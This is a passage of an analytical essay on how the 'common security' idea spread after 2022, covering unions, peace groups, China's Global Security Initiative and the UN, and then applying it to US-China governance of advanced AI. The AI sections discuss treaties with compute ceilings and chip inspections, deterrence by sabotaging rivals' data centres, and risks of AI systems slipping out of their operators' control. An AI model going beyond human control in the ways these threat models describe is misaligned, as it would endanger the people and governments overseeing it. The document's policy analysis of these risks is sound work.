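European governments relied mostly on deterrence after 2022, but unions and peace groups went on citing the 2022 report, and China made a similar phrase part of its foreign policy. The concept had little official support outside Europe before the invasion. Mostly the phrase spread there, often with a meaning very different from the one Palme's commission gave it.

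### The unions and their Russian member

The war divided the members of the ITUC, the global union confederation and one of the report's three publishers. The day after the invasion, the ITUC and its European counterpart, the ETUC, called it a flagrant violation of international law (ITUC and ETUC 2022). The ITUC's largest Russian member, the Federation of Independent Trade Unions of Russia (FNPR), supported the invasion.

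On 7 April 2022, two weeks before the report's launch, the FNPR suspended its ITUC membership. In its letter, the FNPR (2022) accused the ITUC of one-sidedness and said the war was continuing largely because other countries were arming Ukraine. It also said it rejected war as a way to resolve conflicts. Like Alexey Gromyko, the FNPR was linked to the project and professed its principles while backing the invasion.

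Other union bodies acted faster. TUAC (2022), which represents unions at the OECD, suspended the FNPR itself. In November, Ukrainian and Polish unions asked the ITUC's congress in Melbourne to expel it. According to Green Left's *As ITUC meets in Melbourne, Ukrainian, Polish unionists call on global union* (2022), they accused it of forcibly taking over Ukrainian unions in the occupied areas. The ITUC had still not expelled the FNPR by April 2024, when CETUN's *Solidarity with Ukrainian and Belarusian Trade Unions* (2024), a statement by unions from nine central European countries, repeated the demand. The unions pointed out that Vladimir Putin had just thanked the FNPR at its own congress for supporting Russian soldiers. They also wanted the ITUC to stop nominating FNPR officials to the governing body of the International Labour Organization. The Geneva Observer's *Anger and Consternation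 within European Trade Unions* called the debate over this question acrimonious.

The ITUC could argue that a body committed to dialogue should remain open to the FNPR, whose self-suspension spared it a divisive vote. But the Ukrainians objected to more than the FNPR's opinions. In a similar case, the National Union of Journalists of Ukraine's *Russian Union of Journalists expelled from International Federation of Journalists* (2026) reports that the federation expelled a Russian member in May 2026 that had opened branches in occupied Ukraine. The ITUC's next world congress meets in Vienna in November 2027, according to the Federation of Trade Unions of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *ITUC general council outlines priorities of the trade union agenda* (2026).

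Even so, the ITUC does not excuse Russia's invasion. Its general secretary, Luc Triangle, visited Ukraine in May 2024 and said, in the ITUC's *Ukraine*, that nobody could justify the war by referring to history.

### What the unions did with the report

The ITUC took up common security again in a paper for its General Council, which met in Brasília in December 2024. The paper, translated into Danish as *Fred og fælles sikkerhed* (2024), repeats many of the report's recommendations, including the annual 2 percent cut in military spending and the creation of 575 million new jobs by 2030. It keeps the 2030 deadline, although nobody had started the eight-year programme and two years had already passed.

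The ITUC improved on the report in some ways. It added chemical and biological weapons, which the 2022 report had dropped, and acknowledged that international law permits force in certain circumstances. It left out the call to reassess existing alliances. It described AI, cyber warfare, space systems and hypersonic missiles as a new arms race that could be even more destructive than the first Cold War's. But the paper does not mention Russia, Ukraine or any other current war. This presumably made it easier for unions around the world to agree on, but it also meant avoiding the hardest case.

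The secretariat asked the council to comment on the paper's vision and to comment on or approve its plan of action. A month later, the ITUC's Asia-Pacific organisation told its members that the confederation had recently emphasised common security. The organisation traced the idea to the Palme Commission.

European unions first moved towards the report and then away from it. In June 2024 the ETUC's *Ensuring security* (2024) cited it as an example of a new approach to security, but also demanded the withdrawal of Russian troops, which the report had not done. By April 2025 Donald Trump was back in office and the EU was planning to rearm. The ETUC's *Resolution on peace and security* (2025) does not contain the phrase "common security". The ETUC still objected to ever more money for weapons, but also wanted European forces that could work together and joint purchasing with less duplication.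 It asked for good pay and secure jobs at companies that received defence money, whereas the 2022 report had wanted to convert such companies to civilian work.

In 2025, for the eightieth anniversary of the atomic bombings of Japan, the ITUC, the International Peace Bureau and the Palme Center joined Greenpeace, Oxfam and other groups in calling for "a new model of common security". The ITUC's *Historic Multi-Movement Call To Action* identifies a "billionaire coup" as the main threat. The model it describes includes nuclear disarmament, living wages, a UN tax convention and wider social protection, but no call to consider a rival's security.

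### The peace bureau and the Vienna summit

The IPB and its partners held a summit for peace in Ukraine in Vienna on 10 and 11 June 2023. Its final declaration condemned Russia's invasion as illegal and called for an immediate ceasefire and negotiations. Two days before the summit opened, the Austrian trade union federation, ÖGB, had cancelled the organisers' use of its conference centre after criticism of the event from Ukraine's ambassador and others. The ÖGB belongs to the ITUC, which, like the IPB, was one of the report's publishers.

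The critics mainly objected that an immediate ceasefire would leave Russia holding the territory it had taken. They also suspected the organisers of blaming NATO, and had some grounds for this in the IPB's own writings. Before the report came out, Reiner Braun drafted notes for the IPB on what the Palme Commission's ideas should mean today, and included the "dissolution of military pacts, especially the NATO". The notes were meant to start a discussion, but they show how at least one of the publishers could read the report's vague recommendation to reassess alliances.

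Joseph Gerson, an American vice-president of the IPB who had contributed to Braun's notes, explained common security much better than the report did. In his April 2023 talk *Negotiations and Common Security for Ukraine and the New Cold War*, he described it as a hard-headed exchange in which each side names what it most fears from the other, and both then negotiate to reduce those threats without making either side less secure. For Ukraine, he suggested starting with guarantees of its sovereignty and major Russian withdrawals in return for legal neutrality.

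Gerson's proposal addresses withdrawal, which the report did not. But Ukraine had already tried neutrality. Its law ruled out joining any military alliance from 2010 until December 2014, and Russia seized Crimea during that time. Ukraine's security would therefore depend mostly on the guarantees, and Gerson did not explain who would give them or what the guarantors would have to do.

Gerson had also been listening in on confidential talks among current and former officials and advisers from Russia, Europe and the United States. He reported that some Americans expected Ukraine to join NATO within five years and thought membership might restrain it. Europeans replied that their countries would block Ukraine's membership. Russians feared that Ukraine would drag NATO into a nuclear war, and they saw "de-escalation" as defeat. The participants were doing what common security recommends, and they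 evidently learned much about each other's fears. But a government that sees de-escalation as defeat may still refuse to compromise, even if it understands its rival well.

### Proposals for Asia

Gerson's own organisation, the IPB and Peace MOMO, a South Korean group, started a project to apply common security to both Europe and East Asia. The Olof Palme International Center and its partners had warned in 2022 that a collision between American and Chinese ships or aircraft near Taiwan or in the South China Sea could have terrible consequences. They recommended talks between Washington and Beijing but nothing specific to either place. Gerson offered several possibilities:

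- **Taiwan:** a formula to replace "one country, two systems" that would protect Taiwan's democracy and provide for peaceful reunification with China.
- **South China Sea:** respect for the 2016 arbitration ruling on the sea, and a code of conduct.
- **Korea:** a peace agreement in place of the 1953 armistice, fewer troops, and a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Northeast Asia.

The first proposal favours Beijing, because surveys in Taiwan have long found that far more people prefer some version of the status quo than unification. The second favours the Philippines, which brought the arbitration case and won most of it, and China rejects the ruling. A nuclear-free zone would require North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, but in 2022 it passed a law declaring its status as a nuclear state irreversible. Each proposal would have to offer the losing side something in return, and Gerson had only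 sketched them. He said the project's organisers did not overestimate their impact.

Campaigners have made the report available in Asia through a Chinese translation on the project's website, Common Security. *Tectonic Geopolitical Changes & Their Nuclear Implications*, on the website of Gerson's Campaign for Peace, Disarmament and Common Security, presents the report's aims in the context of the wars in Ukraine and Palestine. There is no sign that any Asian government has taken up the report.

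### China's Global Security Initiative

Xi Jinping announced China's Global Security Initiative on 21 April 2022, the day the report came out (Sundström, 2022). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Delivers a Keynote Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2022) records that he spoke by video that morning to the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China.

The shared wording was almost certainly a coincidence, because each side had its own source for it. According to Xinhua's *Xi proposes Global Security Initiative* (2022), Xi's first point was a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security", a formula he had introduced in 2014. *Common Security 2022*, drafted in Stockholm, took the term from Palme.

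The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a fuller version, *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, in February 2023. It can be compared clause by clause with the Common Security 2022 report.

| Subject | The 2022 report | China's concept paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Inviolable borders; Russia's invasion violated the UN Charter | Territorial integrity and non-interference; dialogue to settle the "Ukraine crisis" |
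| Alliances | Deter new ones and reassess existing ones | Reject "bloc confrontation"; take every country's legitimate security concerns seriously |
| Human rights | No peace or development without them; China is among the least free countries | No clause on them; each country chooses its own social system |
| Nuclear weapons | Abolition, no first use, an end to modernisation | Dialogue to reduce the risk of war; support for nuclear-weapon-free zones |
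| Military spending | Cut it by 2 percent a year | Nothing |
| AI | Ban autonomous weapons and automated nuclear command | An international body to govern AI, with broad participation |

The two texts are most alike on sovereignty, where they share a weakness. China's foreign ministry calls territorial integrity the "basic premise" of the initiative and attention to legitimate security concerns an "important principle". That order implies that Ukraine's borders should come before Russia's worries about NATO. But China has never said that Russia violated Ukraine's territorial integrity. Three days after the concept paper, China published a twelve-point proposal for Ukraine, which the Jamestown Foundation's *The Global Security Initiative* describes as a call to end the fighting and hold peace talks. Like the 2022 report, the proposal did not call for Russian troops to leave.

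The texts differ most on human rights, where China's is closer to the 1982 report. Like Palme's commission, China treats security as a right of nations. It does not consider Taiwan a country, so under its principles the island is an internal matter in which other governments should not interfere. Under the 2022 principle, Taiwan's 23 million people have the same right to freedom from fear as anyone else.

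China's concept paper also says little about the country's own weapons. SIPRI estimated that China had about 350 nuclear warheads at the start of 2022 and at least 600 three years later. China has pledged since 1964 never to use them first. The report called for every nuclear power to make this pledge, but the concept paper does not mention it. The paper objects to blocs, chiefly American alliances, though China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961.

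China's use of the word has more likely harmed than helped the concept in Western capitals, though the effect is hard to measure. A Western minister who speaks of common security now risks sounding as if the phrase came from Moscow or Beijing. China's initiative includes indivisible security, the principle that Russia had just used against Ukraine, and the US State Department responded in April 2022 that Beijing was repeating the Kremlin's language. The Jamestown Foundation saw the initiative as an attempt to present China as an alternative to the United States as a security partner. *When the process matters more than the content*, published by the EU's security institute (EUISS), recalls that at first even Chinese diplomats had only a vague idea of what the initiative contained but had to mention it anyway. After two years, the journal China Leadership Monitor still found it broad and vague,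 probably by design.

The damage was limited, since Russia's draft treaties had already made such language suspect. China's wording could even be useful to its neighbours. A Philippine diplomat can cite Beijing's promise not to seek security at the expense of others and ask how it applies to Chinese coastguard ships that fire water cannon at Philippine boats.

### Traces at the United Nations

The Palme Center tried to bring the report to the UN. In May 2023, two months before Secretary-General António Guterres published his New Agenda for Peace, Sundström and Lindh offered a selection of the report's recommendations. They kept the one on 575 million jobs but left out two of the better ones, the bans on automated nuclear command and on attacks on early-warning satellites. They also left out the proposal for regular UN peace conferences, which is odd because their text was about the UN.

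Sundström and Lindh quoted Guterres's remarks at an August 2022 Security Council meeting on "promoting common security through dialogue and cooperation". China, which held the council's presidency that month, had called the debate. In the passage they quoted, however, Guterres spoke of the "collective security system".

The New Agenda for Peace resembles the report in places. Guterres wanted to repair regional security arrangements and conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. But both texts built on his *Our Common Agenda* of 2021, which probably explains the resemblance. Governments requested his 2025 study of military budgets in the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, but did not promise any cuts.

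Stefan Löfven, who had spoken at the project's launch seminar, was the most likely link between the report and the UN. In 2022 he became co-chair of an advisory board that Guterres had set up on international cooperation. That September he wrote for SIPRI that governments should invest in "peace and common security", but he did not mention the report. The board's own proposals, published the next year, used the term "collective security" instead. In its *Trade Union Priorities for the UN "Pact for the Future"*, the ITUC asks for nuclear disarmament and for money to be moved from weapons to social needs, but it does not use the phrase "common security" either.

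It is easy to overestimate the report's influence by counting everyone who used its vocabulary.

| Text | Refers to the 2022 report | Uses "common security" |
|---|---|---|
| Sundström and Lindh, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Gerson, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| ETUC, June 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| ITUC, December 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Löfven, 2022 | No | Yes |
| China's concept paper, 2023 | No | Yes |
| ITUC on the Pact for the Future | No | No |
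| ETUC, April 2025 | No | No |

Every text in the table that refers to the report comes from one of its publishers, a close associate or a sister organisation.

### Governments that did not take sides

On 2 March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Five voted against, and 35 abstained, including China, India and South Africa. Brazil and Indonesia voted in favour but refused to impose sanctions. In *Paper details way to achieve world peace*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhang (2023) reports that more than 80 countries and regional organisations support China's Global Security Initiative. The initiative's text is so vague that a government can endorse it to please a trading partner, so the number is weak evidence of what these countries think about security.

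South Africa came closest to Palme's reasoning. President Cyril Ramaphosa told parliament in March 2022 that NATO could have avoided the war by heeding warnings that its expansion would cause instability, though he added that South Africa could not condone the use of force. In June 2023 he and other African leaders took a ten-point plan to Kyiv and Moscow. Its points included respect for sovereignty under the UN Charter, security guarantees for all countries, and grain and fertiliser exports, which were urgent for countries that imported both. Ukraine would not negotiate before Russia withdrew, and Putin disputed the plan's premises.

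That same month, Indonesia's defence minister, Prabowo Subianto, proposed that both armies pull back 15 kilometres from their positions. The UN would monitor the strip between them and hold a referendum in disputed areas. The strip resembles the zone the commission proposed in 1982, but that zone would have followed a border both sides accepted in practice, while Prabowo's would have run through Ukraine. Ukraine's defence minister said the proposal sounded like a Russian plan.

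India had more ordinary reasons to stay out. Russia supplied much of its weaponry, and after the invasion India bought large amounts of cheap Russian oil. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, told Putin in September 2022 that this was not an era of war. But India has not endorsed China's initiative, and soldiers from both countries died on their disputed border in 2020. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for peace talks and refused to supply ammunition to Ukraine. He met the ITUC's delegation during its Brasília meeting, but the Brazilian government's *President Lula Welcomes Representatives from International Trade Unions* (2024) lists the topics as decent work, climate change, poverty and inequality, not common security.

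African governments also opposed Moscow at times. Kenya's ambassador told the Security Council just before the invasion that Africans had accepted the borders they inherited from colonial empires rather than fight over them, and that Russia should do the same. In September 2024, Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future at the last minute to stress non-interference. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's states, asked the General Assembly not to consider the amendment, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7.

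Some countries outside Europe had practised common security long before the report, usually under other names. Treaties ban nuclear weapons from Latin America, Africa, Southeast Asia, the South Pacific and Central Asia, but Europe has never had such a treaty. Argentina and Brazil, which both ran secret nuclear programmes in the 1980s, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, so neither government has to rely on the other's assurances. Both countries had recently returned to civilian rule, and neither had built a bomb, so they had much less to give up than the United States and Russia.

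## Common security and proposals for advanced AI

Some researchers and diplomats want the United States and China to cooperate on advanced AI much as Argentina and Brazil do on nuclear inspections. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at least as capable as today's best, including possible systems far more capable than people. Palme's reasoning would apply if an accident with such a system could harm the country that built it as badly as its rival.

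### Who has used the term

Hardly anyone seems to have applied "common security" in Palme's sense to advanced AI. The Olof Palme International Center and later advocates such as Müller discussed AI only as a military technology.

China has made the clearest explicit use of common security in a proposal for AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, it asks all countries to commit to common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security, a formula Xi Jinping has used since 2014. Chinese diplomats attach that formula to most subjects, so its appearance here is weak evidence that Beijing accepts Palme's argument as applied to AI.

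The argument for common security is more widespread than the name. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) argue, much as Palme's commission did about nuclear war, that the worst risks from AI cross borders, so a government may be unable to protect its citizens unless it cooperates with others. They propose a convention with stricter rules for more dangerous systems, and a joint international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to build the riskiest permitted systems.

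Shortly before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) applied the point to the two leading AI powers. People could misuse a powerful model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether a company in San Francisco or Shenzhen built it.

There is no sign that these authors took the idea from Palme. Anyone who thinks for long about a danger that crosses borders is likely to arrive at it, so their proposals are evidence that people reach the argument naturally, but not that the 1982 report or its successor influenced anyone.

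### Greminger's case for a compact

Thomas Greminger was secretary general of the OSCE from 2017 to 2020 and now directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation that trains diplomats and officers. In July 2026 Trump told reporters that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period". Greminger (2026) responded in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* with an appeal to self-interest. He writes that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that this instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation is not. In his view, the rivals would need only a shared perception of threat. This argument is very close to Palme's, but Greminger mentions neither Palme nor common security.

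He supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, which the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed that July. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes how it might work:

1. Governments agree on a short list of extreme risks: cyber attacks that escalate, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control.
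2. They agree which systems need special scrutiny. The suggested mark is training that uses about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations, combined with abilities well beyond those of earlier systems.
3. Somebody tests each of these systems for the listed dangers before its release.
4. Companies report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control, within about 72 hours.

Each country would write its own rules, with no world regulator. Some of the rules are already similar. South Korea and a Chinese standards body both use thresholds near 10²⁶, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress aims for something comparable. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which American developers would give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release.

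However, countries can adopt similar rules at home without showing restraint towards a rival. If the American government tests American models for knowledge of germ weapons, Americans are safer whatever China does. The compact is therefore easy to accept, but it requires little that each side would not do alone.

Much of the danger on the list also comes from third parties. The United States and China both fear that terrorists will get hold of a capable model, and in May the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a protocol to prevent this. The best precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated during the Vietnam War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Greminger is right that enemies can make such agreements, but the two superpowers went on enlarging the world's nuclear stockpile for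 almost twenty years afterwards. An AI compact could work just as well against terrorists without slowing the race between the United States and China.

His other precedents vary in strength. Governments protected the ozone layer partly because chemical companies had found substitutes for the gases that damaged it. He also mentions climate change, where countries have agreed on goals much more readily than they have met them. Advanced AI is more like climate change, because nobody has a harmless substitute that would give a government the same advantages.

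### A treaty for governments that distrust each other

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States propose a treaty to stop the race to superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think developers are not on course to learn how to control it in time. The treaty would halt progress towards it until the danger has passed, possibly for decades.

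They expect China to suspect the United States of hiding chips, and the United States to suspect China. Their design therefore gives each government ways to check the other. The first rules concern the amount of computation that goes into training a new model, which they count in floating-point operations, or single calculations:

| Calculations used in training | Rule under the treaty |
|---|---|
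| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ceiling would allow, and scrutiny under the compact that Greminger supports would begin only at a hundred times the ceiling. With the ceiling in place, people could keep using existing models, and companies could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

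Governments can check such a limit because training a leading model requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Coalition members would first locate existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence services and inspections at short notice. Chip factories would report new production. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment at a monitored site. Inspectors with physical access to the site would check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips can later do some of this checking and reduce the number of visits.

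This is a more promising start than anyone has found for autonomous weapons, because a data centre is large, hot and hard to hide, while the forbidden part of an autonomous weapon may be a few lines of software. Inspectors would still need to enter places where companies keep their most valuable secrets and armed forces may keep theirs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

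Limits on chips would also become less effective. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and its developer would no longer need anyone's approval. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better training methods. Perhaps a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would watch for violations through interviews, informers and intelligence.

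The research ban is the weakest part of the design, although it follows from the rest. It is hard to enforce because inspectors can count chips but can't detect an idea a scientist has at home. A government with the power to question researchers about their work might also misuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few company executives would endanger freedom more. That may be true, but the ban would still be hard to enforce.

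Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a forbidden project by other means. This is a shift from common security towards collective security, because the treaty's members would act together against a violator. Joint action might stop a small country, but nobody could safely force the United States or China to comply. The treaty would therefore last between those two only as long as each preferred it to a race.

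Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the halt does not exist, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. AI companies would also have commercial reasons to oppose it. American export controls are another obstacle. Chip tracking is easiest when a few manufacturers supply the whole world, but the controls give China a reason to build its own industry. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China is allowed to buy. He thought this was because the Chinese were developing their own chips, though he also thought they were many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors will depend on China's own records to track the chips it makes.

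### Winning the race

Supporters of racing think the first country to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no rival could recover. If they are right, a country that shows restraint could lose not only some trade or prestige but also its ability to resist a government that raced ahead.

A supporter of racing can also accept that AI is dangerous, and argue that if somebody is going to build such a system, the more careful country should build it first and have time to spare for safety. Bessent makes a related argument about current models, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyber attacks.

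*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, attacks this case, arguing that American export controls have cost chip companies dearly, provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths and prevented agreement on AI safety, without keeping Chinese firms from the frontier. Its main evidence is DeepSeek's models. But it also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who said that DeepSeek might come closer to the frontier if it had as much computing power as it wanted, so the controls may have slowed China without stopping it.

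The size of the lead matters more to the safety argument. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States had paused in 2025, the nearest Chinese company would have caught up in about six months. A leader who used the whole lead for safety work would have had that long to solve a problem researchers had worked on for much longer, and nobody could be sure of success. A government that feared losing its lead might well use none of it for safety.

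Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2017 that a race with China could produce safety catastrophes, and later favoured winning one. The Cairo Review essay calls this inconsistent, but the two views are compatible, because someone who thinks a race is dangerous but unavoidable has reason to want the safer side ahead. The disagreement with Greminger is about whether a race is unavoidable, and governments that assume it is make one more likely.

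### Deterrence between AI powers

Others hope that fear will restrain both sides. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang set out such a strategy in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* summarises its central idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that aggressively sought dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals, for example through cyber attacks. If every government knows this, none can count on a decisive lead, and racing for one becomes less attractive. The three also want to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to build more chips in the United States.

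Deterrence is attractive because it needs no treaty or inspectors. It would also influence a government that acts out of greed rather than fear, which restraint alone cannot do.

But nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, a launch that satellites can see. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence has to act on a guess about what a foreign laboratory will achieve in the next few months. The Cairo Review essay warns that this uncertainty could lead either country to attack the other's data centres pre-emptively. It adds that Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, if it thought American companies were close to superintelligence.

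For much the same reason, Palme's commission accepted nuclear deterrence only as a stopgap. With AI, the stopgap of threatened sabotage is partly compatible with a treaty that allows inspections. Each side would be less likely to sabotage a rival's harmless data centre if its own inspectors had recently been inside, and the threat of sabotage would make each side more willing to let inspectors in.

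### The model of restraint with a shared danger

The earlier model of German policy towards Russia can be applied to an AI race by replacing "arming" with "racing". The payoffs, which are invented as before, are 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing against a restrained rival, 2 for racing on both sides, and 0 for restraint against a rival that races. Restraint is therefore better only if *p*, the chance that the rival will reciprocate, is above 2/3.

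Suppose each country that races makes an accident more likely, which lowers the value of the outcome by 1 for both countries. Racing is then worth 2 against a restrained rival and 1 against another racer, or 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* on average. Restraint is still worth 4*p*, so it is better whenever *p* is above 1/3. These figures leave out the loss from the rival's racing, which is also 1, because it is the same whatever the first government does.

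Verification instead raises the payoff of restraint against a cheat. If inspectors discover a secret project early, the restrained country can respond before it falls far behind, so suppose that payoff is 1 instead of 0. The average value of restraint is then 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. Without any shared danger, racing is worth 2 + *p*, so restraint is worth more when *p* is above the threshold of 1/2.

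| Assumption | Restraint | Racing | Restraint is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4*p* | 2 + *p* | *p* > 2/3 |
| Own racing adds a shared loss of 1 | 4*p* | 1 + *p* | *p* > 1/3 |
| Verification, no shared loss | 1 + 3*p* | 2 + *p* | *p* > 1/2 |
| Verification and the shared loss | 1 + 3*p* | 1 + *p* | *p* > 0 |
| One racer is as dangerous as two, no verification | 5*p* − 1 | 1 + *p* | *p* > 1/2 |
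| Winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3, no shared loss | 4*p* | 2 + 3*p* | Never |

In the fourth row, a government should still prefer restraint even though it almost completely distrusts its rival. This is the best argument for combining Greminger's attention to the common danger with a treaty that has strong inspections. Neither depends on the other, but together they require very little trust.

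The fifth row shows why only the risk added by one's own racing counts. American officials often object that China will build dangerous systems anyway. If China's racing alone would create the whole danger, American racing adds danger only when China would have held back, and the threshold is 1/2 instead of 1/3. A second racer probably adds some danger, because more laboratories mean more chances of an accident and each has less time for testing with a competitor close behind. Statements about the total risk of AI don't specify how much a second racer adds.

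Leaders also have to believe in the danger. A president who thinks there is a one in ten chance that racing would bring the shared loss of 1 should count that loss as 0.1, which lowers the threshold only from 67 to 63 percent. If she thinks the catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the same chance counts as 1, and the threshold falls to 33 percent. Scher and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to act on. In a 2023 survey they cite of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

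But if the president believes that foreign laboratories would run a 10 percent risk anyway and that American racing would raise it to 11 percent, her decision changes the risk by only one percentage point. Even if she counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10, the added expected loss is back to 0.1, and she should race unless she trusts the rival a great deal. So convincing her that AI may kill everyone may not be enough to make her stop.

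The last row shows why a decisive advantage is appealing. If winning alone is better than mutual restraint, racing is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to hold back. More trust does not change this, but a large enough shared danger can. For a government that values victory at 5, no level of trust makes restraint worthwhile unless it expects its own racing to add a loss of more than 1.

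### What Ukraine suggests about AI agreements

The war in Ukraine gives governments a reason to distrust agreements of this kind. In 1994 Ukraine promised to give up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on its territory, while Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Ukraine kept its promise. Russia had the launch codes, so Ukraine may have given up less than it seems, but a minister deciding whether to limit an AI programme will still remember that Russia broke its promise.

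Talk of shared AI safety could also become as suspect as Russia's appeals to indivisible security. If Chinese diplomats praised shared safety while a hidden laboratory trained a forbidden model, Americans would probably treat the next offer as a deception too, even from a different government.

A secret AI training project that violated an agreement might go unnoticed until it had succeeded. In that respect, it could be worse than Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which was widely known within hours because television showed tanks crossing the border.

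On the other hand, the war in Ukraine has not ended all cooperation between rivals. Russia wanted territory and could reasonably expect to keep what it took, whereas no government gains from losing control of its own AI system. Such an accident would be much more like a false missile alarm than an invasion, and Russia and the United States still share an interest in avoiding false alarms. They restored high-level military contact in February 2026, while the war continued.

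Yet the United States and Russia let New START expire on the same day, although they could destroy each other within an hour, so a shared danger is clearly not enough by itself to make rivals cooperate. AI could also bring economic and military gains that nuclear warheads never offered. A leader who thinks mainly of those gains will see the lead in AI as Putin saw the Donbas, as something to take before somebody else does. The comparison with Ukraine therefore applies fairly well to the race for that lead, but poorly to the risk of AI accidents.

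A Chinese attack on Taiwan would be a territorial war over the island that makes the most advanced chips, and American and Chinese officials might stop warning each other about AI accidents. Palme's commission would have advised them to keep talking. The precedent is discouraging, since China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 just over arms sales to the island.

### AI diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

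Large groups of governments have found it hard to agree on AI. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to. That August the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but neither can restrict what anyone builds.

A second French initiative followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The commitments are so mild that the burden of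 meeting them can hardly explain why the two leading powers didn't sign.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump had already opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him as saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also told the other leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

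Washington and Beijing have made more progress with each other. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. Officials had held their first session by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

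When Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also scheduled another exchange, which the White House expected by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, where the Chinese one uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but reported a parallel agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications.

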